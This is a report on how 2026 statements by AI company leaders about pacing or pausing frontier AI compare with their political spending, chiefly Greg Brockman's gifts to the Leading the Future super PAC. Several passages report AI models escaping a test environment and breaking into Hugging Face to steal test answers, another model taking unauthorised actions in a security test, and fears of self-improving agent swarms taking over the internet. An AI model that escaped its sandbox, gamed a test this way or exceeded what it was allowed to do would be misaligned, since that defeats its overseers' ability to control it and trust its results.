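# AI companies that endorse slowing AI and the money behind groups that oppose AI regulation

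## What counts as a gap between a company's words and its political money

On 29 September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, signed a voluntary AI safety agreement with President Donald Trump and the leaders of five other technology companies. Three weeks later, Reuters reported that Leading the Future, a political group Brockman had helped fund, was spending millions of dollars to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions on AI (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*).

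OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of a few American companies that build the most capable AI models. In 2026, leaders of several of these companies talked publicly about slowing down. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, count Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, among the loudest advocates of a slowdown. They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." Meanwhile, the industry was putting money into that year's congressional elections, including to groups that want fewer rules for AI and groups that want more.

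A position gap is a difference between what a company or its leaders say publicly about AI policy and what they fund or lobby for. Other industries have similar gaps. In an example from the business school HEC Paris, a drug company may speak up for affordable medicines while funding a trade association that defeats attempts to lower prices. Comparing statements with payments can reveal a gap, but it doesn't show the motive. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group that exists to counter Leading the Future, told Rozen that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". He may be right, but a donor can also dislike part of what a group does, misjudge the group, or change their mind after paying, and Brockman himself wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation".

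Four tests help to decide whether a particular pairing of words and money is a gap: actor (whether the speaker also made the payment), policy (whether the words and the money concern the same policy), timing (whether they overlap in time), and visibility (whether the payer hid the payment or made it openly where few people looked). Using these tests requires some knowledge of where political money in the United States can go.

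### Super PACs, nonprofits, trade associations and lobbyists

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat candidates. It may buy its own advertisements ("vote against Jones"), but it may not give money to federal candidates or coordinate the advertisements with their campaigns. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces the form to two 2010 court rulings, Citizens United and SpeechNow. Individuals, corporations and unions may give without limit, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not give at all, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. Super PACs must report their donors. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs.

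A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code, is an advocacy organisation whose official purpose is "social welfare". The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) explains that it may lobby without limit and may campaign for or against candidates as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. The IRS, the federal tax agency, warns that such a group may owe tax on its political spending. The form attracts some donors because the nonprofit generally does not have to name them in public. Election spending by groups that conceal where the money came from is usually called dark money, the term used in the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits often work in pairs. Leading the Future, for example, has an affiliated 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build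 American AI. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name, but the original donor may stay unknown.

Companies in the same industry fund trade associations, which lobby in their own name. The tax code gives these associations much the same freedom to lobby and campaign as 501(c)(4) nonprofits. The Center for Political Accountability's *Maintaining an Ethical Compass in Turbulent Times* (2026) adds up the political spending that public companies in all industries disclosed for 2015 to 2022. Trade associations received about $1.39 billion, more than half of the total, while 501(c)(4) nonprofits received $166 million. Both figures are minimums, because they include only what companies chose to disclose.

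Lobbying means trying to influence what lawmakers and officials do on a bill or regulation, including what a bill contains and whether it comes to a vote. A registered lobbyist does this for pay and files public reports naming the client. Lobbyists may work on a company's own staff or for an outside firm, and trade associations and nonprofits hire them too. Super PACs instead try to influence who gets elected to vote on bills.

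### Whose words and whose money

Brockman signed the September agreement on behalf of OpenAI, but according to the company, the $25 million he and his wife gave to Leading the Future was a personal gift. So even in the opening example, the same man signed and paid in different capacities. In a 1 June statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had made no donations to any super PAC, that employees who give "speak for themselves and not OpenAI", and that no outside political group represents its views.

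If that account is accurate, the gift should be compared first with Brockman's own statements. Comparing it with OpenAI's statements requires a further argument. One such argument is that a company's president has more say over its policy than an engineer does, and outsiders will interpret his donations accordingly. "Contributions by top executives can pose a serious risk to a company," Bruce Freed, the president of the Center for Political Accountability, told the business magazine Inc. (2026). But this argument is about reputation, and it doesn't make a personal donation a corporate one.

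A gap is easiest to identify when the money comes from a company's own accounts, because the company has both spoken and paid. An investor's gift is less closely tied to the company than an executive's. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz holds a stake in OpenAI and has funded Leading the Future, but a company does not direct its shareholders' politics. A company does pay its trade association, but it shares the decisions with every other member. Sustainable Views' *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (2024) reported that some chief sustainability officers called the mismatch between their employers' climate positions and their associations' lobbying "devastating". The companies stayed because membership brought them too many other benefits.

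Sometimes the parties dispute who paid. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a May 2026 text message in which Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of four entities funding his work. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given anything. Build American AI is a nonprofit that does not have to publish its donors, so the public record cannot show which account is right.

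Pooled totals make the actor test impossible to apply. The Campaign Legal Center says that AI developers "like OpenAI and Anthropic" and individuals including Altman, Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have together given over $180 million. That total is a fair measure of the industry's weight in the election, but it doesn't help in judging any one company's sincerity. The Center also counts OpenAI among the donors less than four months after OpenAI denied giving to super PACs.

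### Which policy the money works against

News coverage often describes a donor as "against AI regulation", which can mean at least three things: opposing a pause, opposing state AI laws, or opposing a particular bill or candidate.

A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing more capable AI models. Pacing, the word Altman used, means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Signatories to the September agreement promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings, and they said "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. The agreement requires neither a pause nor pacing, so an executive could sign it and pay for a campaign against a pause without contradicting it. Leading the Future says it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". On a plain reading, the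 group would oppose a compulsory pause but could accept audits, though much depends on who decides what is undue.

State laws raise the issue of preemption, in which federal law stops states from passing or enforcing their own rules. Congress may, for example, set a "regulatory ceiling", a level of strictness that states may not exceed (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023, *Federal Preemption*). There are respectable reasons for wanting one. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, find three in the history of earlier technologies: to keep conflicting laws from splitting a national industry, to stop one unusual state from setting policy for everybody, and to use expertise that only the federal government has. Car makers fought California's first limits on exhaust emissions in the 1960s, but asked for a national standard once New York and Pennsylvania began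 to consider limits of their own.

A company can support a strict federal rule and oppose state rules without contradiction. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, give the federal government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A lobbyist for that draft would be promoting both preemption and a serious restriction. Amodei, by contrast, favours regulation and has called preemption of state rules "too blunt".

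Calling for a "national standard" does not justify blocking state AI laws when nothing would replace them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing nearly any law aimed specifically at AI. Bullock (2025) notes in *AI Federalism* that it would have replaced those laws "with nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anyone who calls for binding safety rules and pays to promote a measure like that has a position gap.

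For bills that fall between a full replacement and none at all, Bullock offers a usable rule: the scope of preemption should match the scope of the accompanying federal policy. If Congress requires AI developers to publish safety information and protects their whistleblowers, it can reasonably displace state laws on those two subjects. It has no reason to override state rules for self-driving cars in the same bill. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, comes fairly close to this. In a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Congressman Scott Peters presented it as one uniform set of transparency and safety standards in place of fifty. By then, its sponsors had narrowed its preemption clause to the catastrophic risks that the bill addresses.

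Support for preemption without new federal rules can also be sincere. In 1978 Congress deregulated air fares and routes and barred states from regulating them, because it had concluded that nobody should. A company that openly argues for treating AI the same way may be wrong, but funding groups that seek such preemption is consistent with what it says.

A spokesperson for the group in the opening example says it wants "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", and Build American AI has run advertisements for a national standard. Whether this support for a national standard is consistent with OpenAI's calls for federal safety rules depends on what the standard would contain and how the candidates the group supports would vote on it.

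The policy test is hardest to apply to spending on candidates. By June 2026 Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI models, after spending millions against Alex Bores, the politician who sponsored it. A candidate holds many positions, so spending against one is weaker evidence of the spender's position on a particular bill than instructions to a lobbyist would be. It is still evidence, because a group that exists to influence AI policy presumably chooses its targets for their views on AI. Other legislators may also conclude that sponsoring such a law would lead to similar spending against them.

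### Dates and secrecy

The Brockmans made their gift in 2025, according to the FEC records that Gizmodo cites, which was nearly nine months or more before the September 2026 agreement. The sensible period to examine runs from the gift until the group has spent its money, rather than covering only the date of the gift. By that measure there is an overlap, because Leading the Future was still spending in October 2026, in at least 48 House and Senate races. A donor who has changed position in the meantime can say so or refuse to give again, and either would be evidence against a continuing gap.

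The timing test also prevents comparisons that are unfair to companies. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Transformer reports that OpenAI then dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. Comparing the first endorsement with statements made after the second would make a change of position look like a contradiction.

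A gift listed in FEC records is public, even if almost nobody has looked it up. A payment to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit may be hidden, which prevents staff, investors and voters from comparing it with what the company says. Secrecy alone does not create a gap, since many people legally give anonymously to causes they praise in public. But when a company's words and money conflict, secrecy makes an innocent explanation harder to believe.

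### An invented example

Suppose a company called Pell Systems trains large AI models. In April its chief executive, Ruth Ames, tells a Senate committee that Congress should require safety tests before any powerful model goes on sale. A reporter then learns of three payments. The previous autumn, Ames gave $5 million of her own money to a super PAC that backs supporters of preemption and is still buying advertisements. In January, Pell paid $2 million in dues to a trade association, whose lobbyists spent May trying to remove mandatory safety tests from a federal bill. In the week of the hearing, Pell sent $3 million to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit for advertisements urging Congress to block state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place.

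Ames's own gift shows little, though it would look bad in a headline. She testified on Pell's behalf but gave her own money. The gift is on the public record and the spending overlaps with her testimony, but preemption is compatible with compulsory federal tests. The reporter would have to find out how the super PAC's candidates intend to vote on the tests. If most of them have promised to oppose any federal requirement, there is a gap between Ames's words and her money, and Pell should explain it.

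The dues are more serious because the association lobbied against the policy Ames had asked for, within weeks of her request. The association's website lists Pell as a member but does not say how much it pays. Pell's part in the decision is uncertain, since it may have argued against the lobbying and lost. It could show that it disagreed by writing to the senators that the association does not speak for it on this bill. A company that knows about the lobbying, keeps paying and writes no such letter has a position gap.

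The payment to the nonprofit is the hardest for Pell to defend, because the company itself paid, in the same week, through a channel that hid its name. Its one possible reply is that the advertisements concerned state laws and the testimony concerned federal ones. That reply would be adequate if the advertisements had supported preemption as part of the bill containing the tests. The payment would still have been secret, but it would have been consistent with what Ames told the committee. Instead, Pell paid for a campaign that, if it succeeded, would remove the state rules while the tests remained only a proposal, as they were before she spoke.

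## What AI company leaders said about pausing and slowing AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most capable AI models. Elon Musk and the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The institute's *Statement* (2026) admits that nobody heeded the letter. Musk started an AI company, xAI, later in 2023.

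By 2026, AI company leaders were themselves talking about a slowdown, but hardly any wanted what the 2023 signatories had wanted. Most asked for a slowdown that their rivals would join, or for a way to arrange one later. Whether a donation contradicts a leader's statement depends on exactly what the leader asked for.

### From Davos to OpenAI's June plan

In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a slower pace would be safer. They also said they could not slow down alone, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. They were giving opinions and did not propose a mechanism for slowing down, so hardly anything except a campaign against every kind of slowdown would contradict what they said.

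Anthropic made a formal proposal on 4 June. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. If the trend continued, they wrote, an AI system might one day design and train its own successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and people might lose control of the result. They thought the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". (The frontier means the most capable models at a given time, and frontier labs are the companies that build them.)

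Anthropic's statement about its own plans was narrower. It said that if there were a way to check that developers around the world had really slowed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This was a conditional forecast, and the conditions were not met in June. Favaro and Clark noted that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but they did not propose answers. They wrote that one lab could pause by itself immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front. Some accounts left out the conditions. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), for instance, describes the text as a call on the major labs to slow or pause.

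Six days later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for a more immediate step, giving the government the power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He complained that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology.

OpenAI put more weight on governments from the start. On 3 June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) set out a federal safety framework. The company said decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

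On 8 June, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Built for broad benefit* (2026), a company plan that called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say who would decide when slowing was needed. They listed an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's three main goals, and expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that OpenAI needs such systems to make enough progress on alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. But the same capability had led Anthropic to call for a way to slow AI development four days earlier. In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set safety standards and under which countries and companies that follow the rules would get access to the technology,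 according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

### The staff statement and the August pauses

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. A week later more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the employees did not ask any company to slow down at that point. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also found no call for a stop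 or a pause.

Amodei and Pachocki signed the staff petition, and their companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, then endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces both endorsements. Anthropic simply stated its support. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools for doing so. The next day, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That role and its endorsement make it hard for OpenAI to treat the petition as its employees' private opinion.

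The signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count quoted by thezvi that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. SpaceX, which by then included Musk's AI business, was conspicuously absent.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the wording was evasive. The signatories wanted time to "address emerging risks", which could mean dealing with models that break out of tests today or preventing future machines from replacing humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the drafters were right to keep it that way because more people could sign. The ambiguity also makes the statement almost impossible to breach, since a signatory who opposes every actual proposal for slowing AI can reply that they only asked for tools.

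In August it emerged that OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It had also delayed its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting those rules. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

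At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Anthropic also said it hoped the industry would adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

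Both companies paused without waiting for a treaty or a law, so these pauses are better evidence of willingness to slow down than any of the summer's statements. But each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

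### September's calls and the agreement with Trump

In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called for pacing, asking the frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed framework immediately.

OpenAI's most testable statement of the year came five days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. He also wanted international standards for when development should "slow or stop", and said OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough.

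Lehane wrote that the federal requirements he requested should cover only the handful of companies building the most capable systems, and that Congress should not use them to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He also wrote that states should keep legislating until Congress acted. OpenAI could therefore oppose rules for start-ups without contradicting his post, but it would contradict the post if it paid for a campaign to block state AI laws before Congress had replaced them.

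On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the year's most detailed plan for slowing AI. He wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" because AI was speeding up its own development and the models that attacked Hugging Face had acted as a swarm. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

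His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

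Amodei published the essay on his personal website, but the part that commits Anthropic to the first step is a company statement. The other two steps depend on other people. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He said AI progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Musk also backed the essay, according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted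 to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. If Meta pays to defeat a compulsory slowdown, that political spending would be consistent with what Zuckerberg has said.

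Zuckerberg was nevertheless at the White House on 29 September, when six companies signed the voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that he attended with Musk, Brockman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the agreement as four layers of controls and audits. No court will enforce it. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

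In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic had said in June that the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world. A company can want that option and hope never to use it, but the June text might have led readers to expect more support for a pause.

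The table sorts the 2026 statements by speaker and by what they asked for, with an example of conduct that would contradict each.

| Statement | Who was speaking | Action now or means for later | What would count as acting against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos, January | Amodei and Hassabis, personally | Neither | Campaigning against any slowdown, even a shared one |
| Anthropic, 4 June | The company | Means for later | Opposing systems to verify a slowdown |
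| Amodei, 10 June | Amodei, in a personal essay | A law now | Funding opponents of a federal power to block dangerous models |
| Altman and Pachocki, 8 June | The company, through two leaders | Means for later | Opposing any international body able to slow development |
| Staff statement, July | Employees, then Anthropic and OpenAI | Means for later | Lobbying against government work on pacing tools |
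| August pauses | OpenAI and Anthropic | Action already taken | Resuming the work without the promised safeguards |
| Lehane, 9 September | OpenAI | A law now, standards for slowing later | Fighting mandatory federal rules for the largest labs |
| Amodei, 12 September | Amodei, partly committing Anthropic | Evaluators now, shared limits later | Shutting evaluators out, or funding opponents of shared limits |
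| Altman's reply, September | Altman, partly committing OpenAI | Evaluators and slower progress now | Waiting for a law before acting |
| Musk's reply, September | Musk, personally | Support for Amodei's call | Funding opponents of a coordinated slowdown |
| Agreement with Trump, 29 September | Six executives, for their companies | Controls and audits now | Skipping the audits |
| Amodei, November | Amodei, personally | A law now | Funding opponents of legal speed limits |

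### Sincere support or cheap talk

The charitable explanation is that the leaders mean what they say and competition holds them back. Amodei and Hassabis made their January remarks months before Anthropic filed for a stock market listing. The August pauses delayed both companies. ABC News reports that by mid-September OpenAI had said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. A company that praised caution only to sell shares would have little reason to delay the sale. But companies delay listings for many reasons, and the safety explanation is OpenAI's own.

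Sceptics point first to the timing of Anthropic's June proposal, published a week after the company filed confidentially to go public, when investors valued it at $965 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected the proposal was a way to stir up hype. It also noted that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and that it was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

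This objection has some merit, because a slowdown that binds every company tends to keep the leader ahead. Amodei recommended coordinated pacing partly because developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the objection applies less to OpenAI, which supported the slowdown even though Karpf describes it as losing to Anthropic.

A company may also slow down for ordinary business reasons. Albergotti (2026) argues in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that "Safety is the product", since customers will not stay with a company whose AI systems are unreliable. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom considered OpenAI's August effort legitimate and told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without it. The motives of keeping customers and keeping researchers are both sincere, but they could weaken once the products work well enough to sell and the researchers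 have settled down.

### Why "if others also slow" is hard to test

Anthropic said in its June text that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so. No system existed for verifying that, so Anthropic could keep training at full speed without contradicting the text. OpenAI's phrase "when needed" leaves OpenAI just as free, because nobody has agreed on who decides when that is.

Axios compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs would both be safer if both slowed down. If one slows alone, it loses customers and influence to the other. If its rival slows, it can gain by racing ahead. Each lab therefore has a reason to continue whatever the other does. A lab that sincerely wants a joint slowdown and a lab that is bluffing will both keep training models and say they would stop if others did, so an outsider cannot tell them apart by watching their training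 runs.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested a stricter test in June. He said the lab with the best model should refuse to use it for frontier research and give everyone else access. He complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite. But the frontier would still advance under his test, because other labs could use the model to build a better one. Failing the test also would not contradict Anthropic's June text, which offered to slow down only if other developers did too.

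It is more useful to watch what a company does to make a slowdown verifiable. Anthropic said it would help build ways to verify one, and outsiders can check whether it does. Letting in outside evaluators is another step, since it gives rivals some reason to believe a company's promises.

Political spending can be revealing for the same reason. A law that slows every American lab equally removes much of the disadvantage of slowing alone, so a leader held back only by domestic competition should welcome it. If that leader pays to defeat it, competition between American labs doesn't explain why. The leader might still have a good reason, such as that the bill is badly drafted or leaves Chinese developers free to catch up. The danger of authoritarian states building AI first is a central part of Amodei's case against a pause. But these are objections to a particular law, and a donor who holds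 them can be asked what law they would support.

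## Personal gifts by executives: OpenAI's president and Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025, five months before the first of the 2026 statements about slowing AI. In its launch announcement, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group called itself a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators with more than $100 million committed. It named five backers, none of them a developer of frontier models: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine.

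The group promised to support friendly candidates in both parties. It would oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China overtake the United States in AI or keep AI's benefits from the public, as well as the politicians behind those policies. The announcement did not mention a pause; the closest phrase was "unduly constraining or delaying AI development". Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the group would mostly agree with David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar.

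Two political strategists run Leading the Future. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm that works for much of the Republican leadership in Congress. Josh Vlasto worked for the New York Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and since 2023 had been a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, pointed out that the new group was openly following Fairshake's example. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as collecting an enormous fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and rewarding allies in either party.

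Leading the Future funds two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. These two groups buy most of the advertisements, which do not always discuss AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 promoting Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior". The only hint of the sponsor's interest in AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China".

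### Who gave the money

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission on 30 January, lists the group's 2025 donors. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported the gifts to the two party arms. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on the commission's data, adds the gifts made in 2026.

| Donor | Amount | Date | Recipient |
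|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz's management company, credited to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $25 million | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Ron Conway | $500,000 | 21 October 2025 | Think Big |
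| Joe Lonsdale's company | $250,000 | By the end of 2025 | American Mission |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $25 million | 11 February 2026 | Leading the Future |

The gifts total $75.85 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave 66% of that and the Brockmans gave 33%, so four people supplied nearly all the money for a group that had introduced itself as an industry coalition.

By April 2026, the group was announcing that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $64 million more than the donations in the table. Some of the difference could be money for state committees or for Build American AI, the affiliated nonprofit, which would not appear as gifts to a federal super PAC. Some could be promised money, such as the second $25 million that the Brockmans promised but never gave.

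Greg Brockman is the donor, and the filing lists OpenAI only as his employer, because individual donors report where they work on campaign finance forms. The first Andreessen Horowitz entry, by contrast, is a payment from a business. It lists the management company as the contributor, and separate lines credit half the sum to each founder. Perplexity is the only AI company in the table that gave in its own name.

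Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that the Brockmans also gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump. This is easy to confuse with their gift of the same size to Leading the Future, but the Trump group's purpose is not to influence AI policy.

### Which came first

The Brockmans' money reached Leading the Future exactly one year before Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and before the Davos remarks, OpenAI's June plan and the September 2026 agreement with Trump. Brockman therefore did not call for restraint and then pay to prevent it. OpenAI's calls for restraint came from Altman, Pachocki and Lehane, none of whom appears in the table. Brockman signed only the September agreement, which does not require a slowdown.

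The group still had $39.3 million in the bank at the end of 2025, though, and had only just sent $5 million to each of its party arms. It did most of its spending in 2026, during the same months OpenAI was asking for federal safety rules, so Brockman had time to object.

In a May 2026 interview, Brockman said that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. In June he told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give more, which Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes to pressure from employees. Brockman said that the group had become a distraction for people at the company, but he did not say that it was wrong about regulation. Conway went further in October, when an aide said that Conway regretted ever giving to the group, according to Hashim and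 Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

### What OpenAI had to do with the group

The best evidence linking OpenAI itself to Leading the Future is the role of Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. According to a Wall Street Journal account of the group's origins, quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, Lehane, Brockman and Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policies. WIRED reported that Lehane "helped set up" the group. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" but has no current involvement.

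How much Lehane did is less certain. People in AI policy circles believe he picked Vlasto to help run Leading the Future, and neither OpenAI nor the group denied it when Transformer asked. That is weak evidence, but the story is plausible because the two men had worked together before. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, says Lehane effectively created Fairshake while at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and worked closely there with Vlasto. Lehane says he advised Brockman on political giving only "in a very general way" and has given Leading the Future no feedback since its launch.

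OpenAI gave its fullest account in a statement on 1 June 2026, writing that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". It also said that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no political action committee funded by employees. The denial about directing LTF is in the present tense, and the statement doesn't mention Lehane's part in the group's founding. That omission matters because OpenAI asked readers to judge its policy views by what it says and does publicly, and it left employees who welcomed the statement with an incomplete history.

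The June list of things OpenAI had not funded also leaves out 501(c)(4) nonprofits, the only kind of group that could have taken its money without naming it as a donor, but other statements address them. In February Lehane told CNN that OpenAI was not yet contributing to such nonprofits or to political action committees, because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. After the June statement, a spokesperson denied that OpenAI had given to Build American AI. But in May OpenAI had told WIRED, in substance, that it had provided neither funding "nor any other support" to either group. That denial was too broad, because advice from the company's most senior lobbyist is support in the ordinary sense of the word.

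### The text messages

The only direct evidence that OpenAI itself paid is a text message of 3 May, in which Nathan Leamer of Build American AI told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his funders. When he was later asked how the work was divided, Leamer said that "the corporate funders all have a say", but that these funders dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, whose super PAC paid for Leamer's team.

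OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied it, and Jesse Hunt, the group's spokesman, added that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make the decisions.

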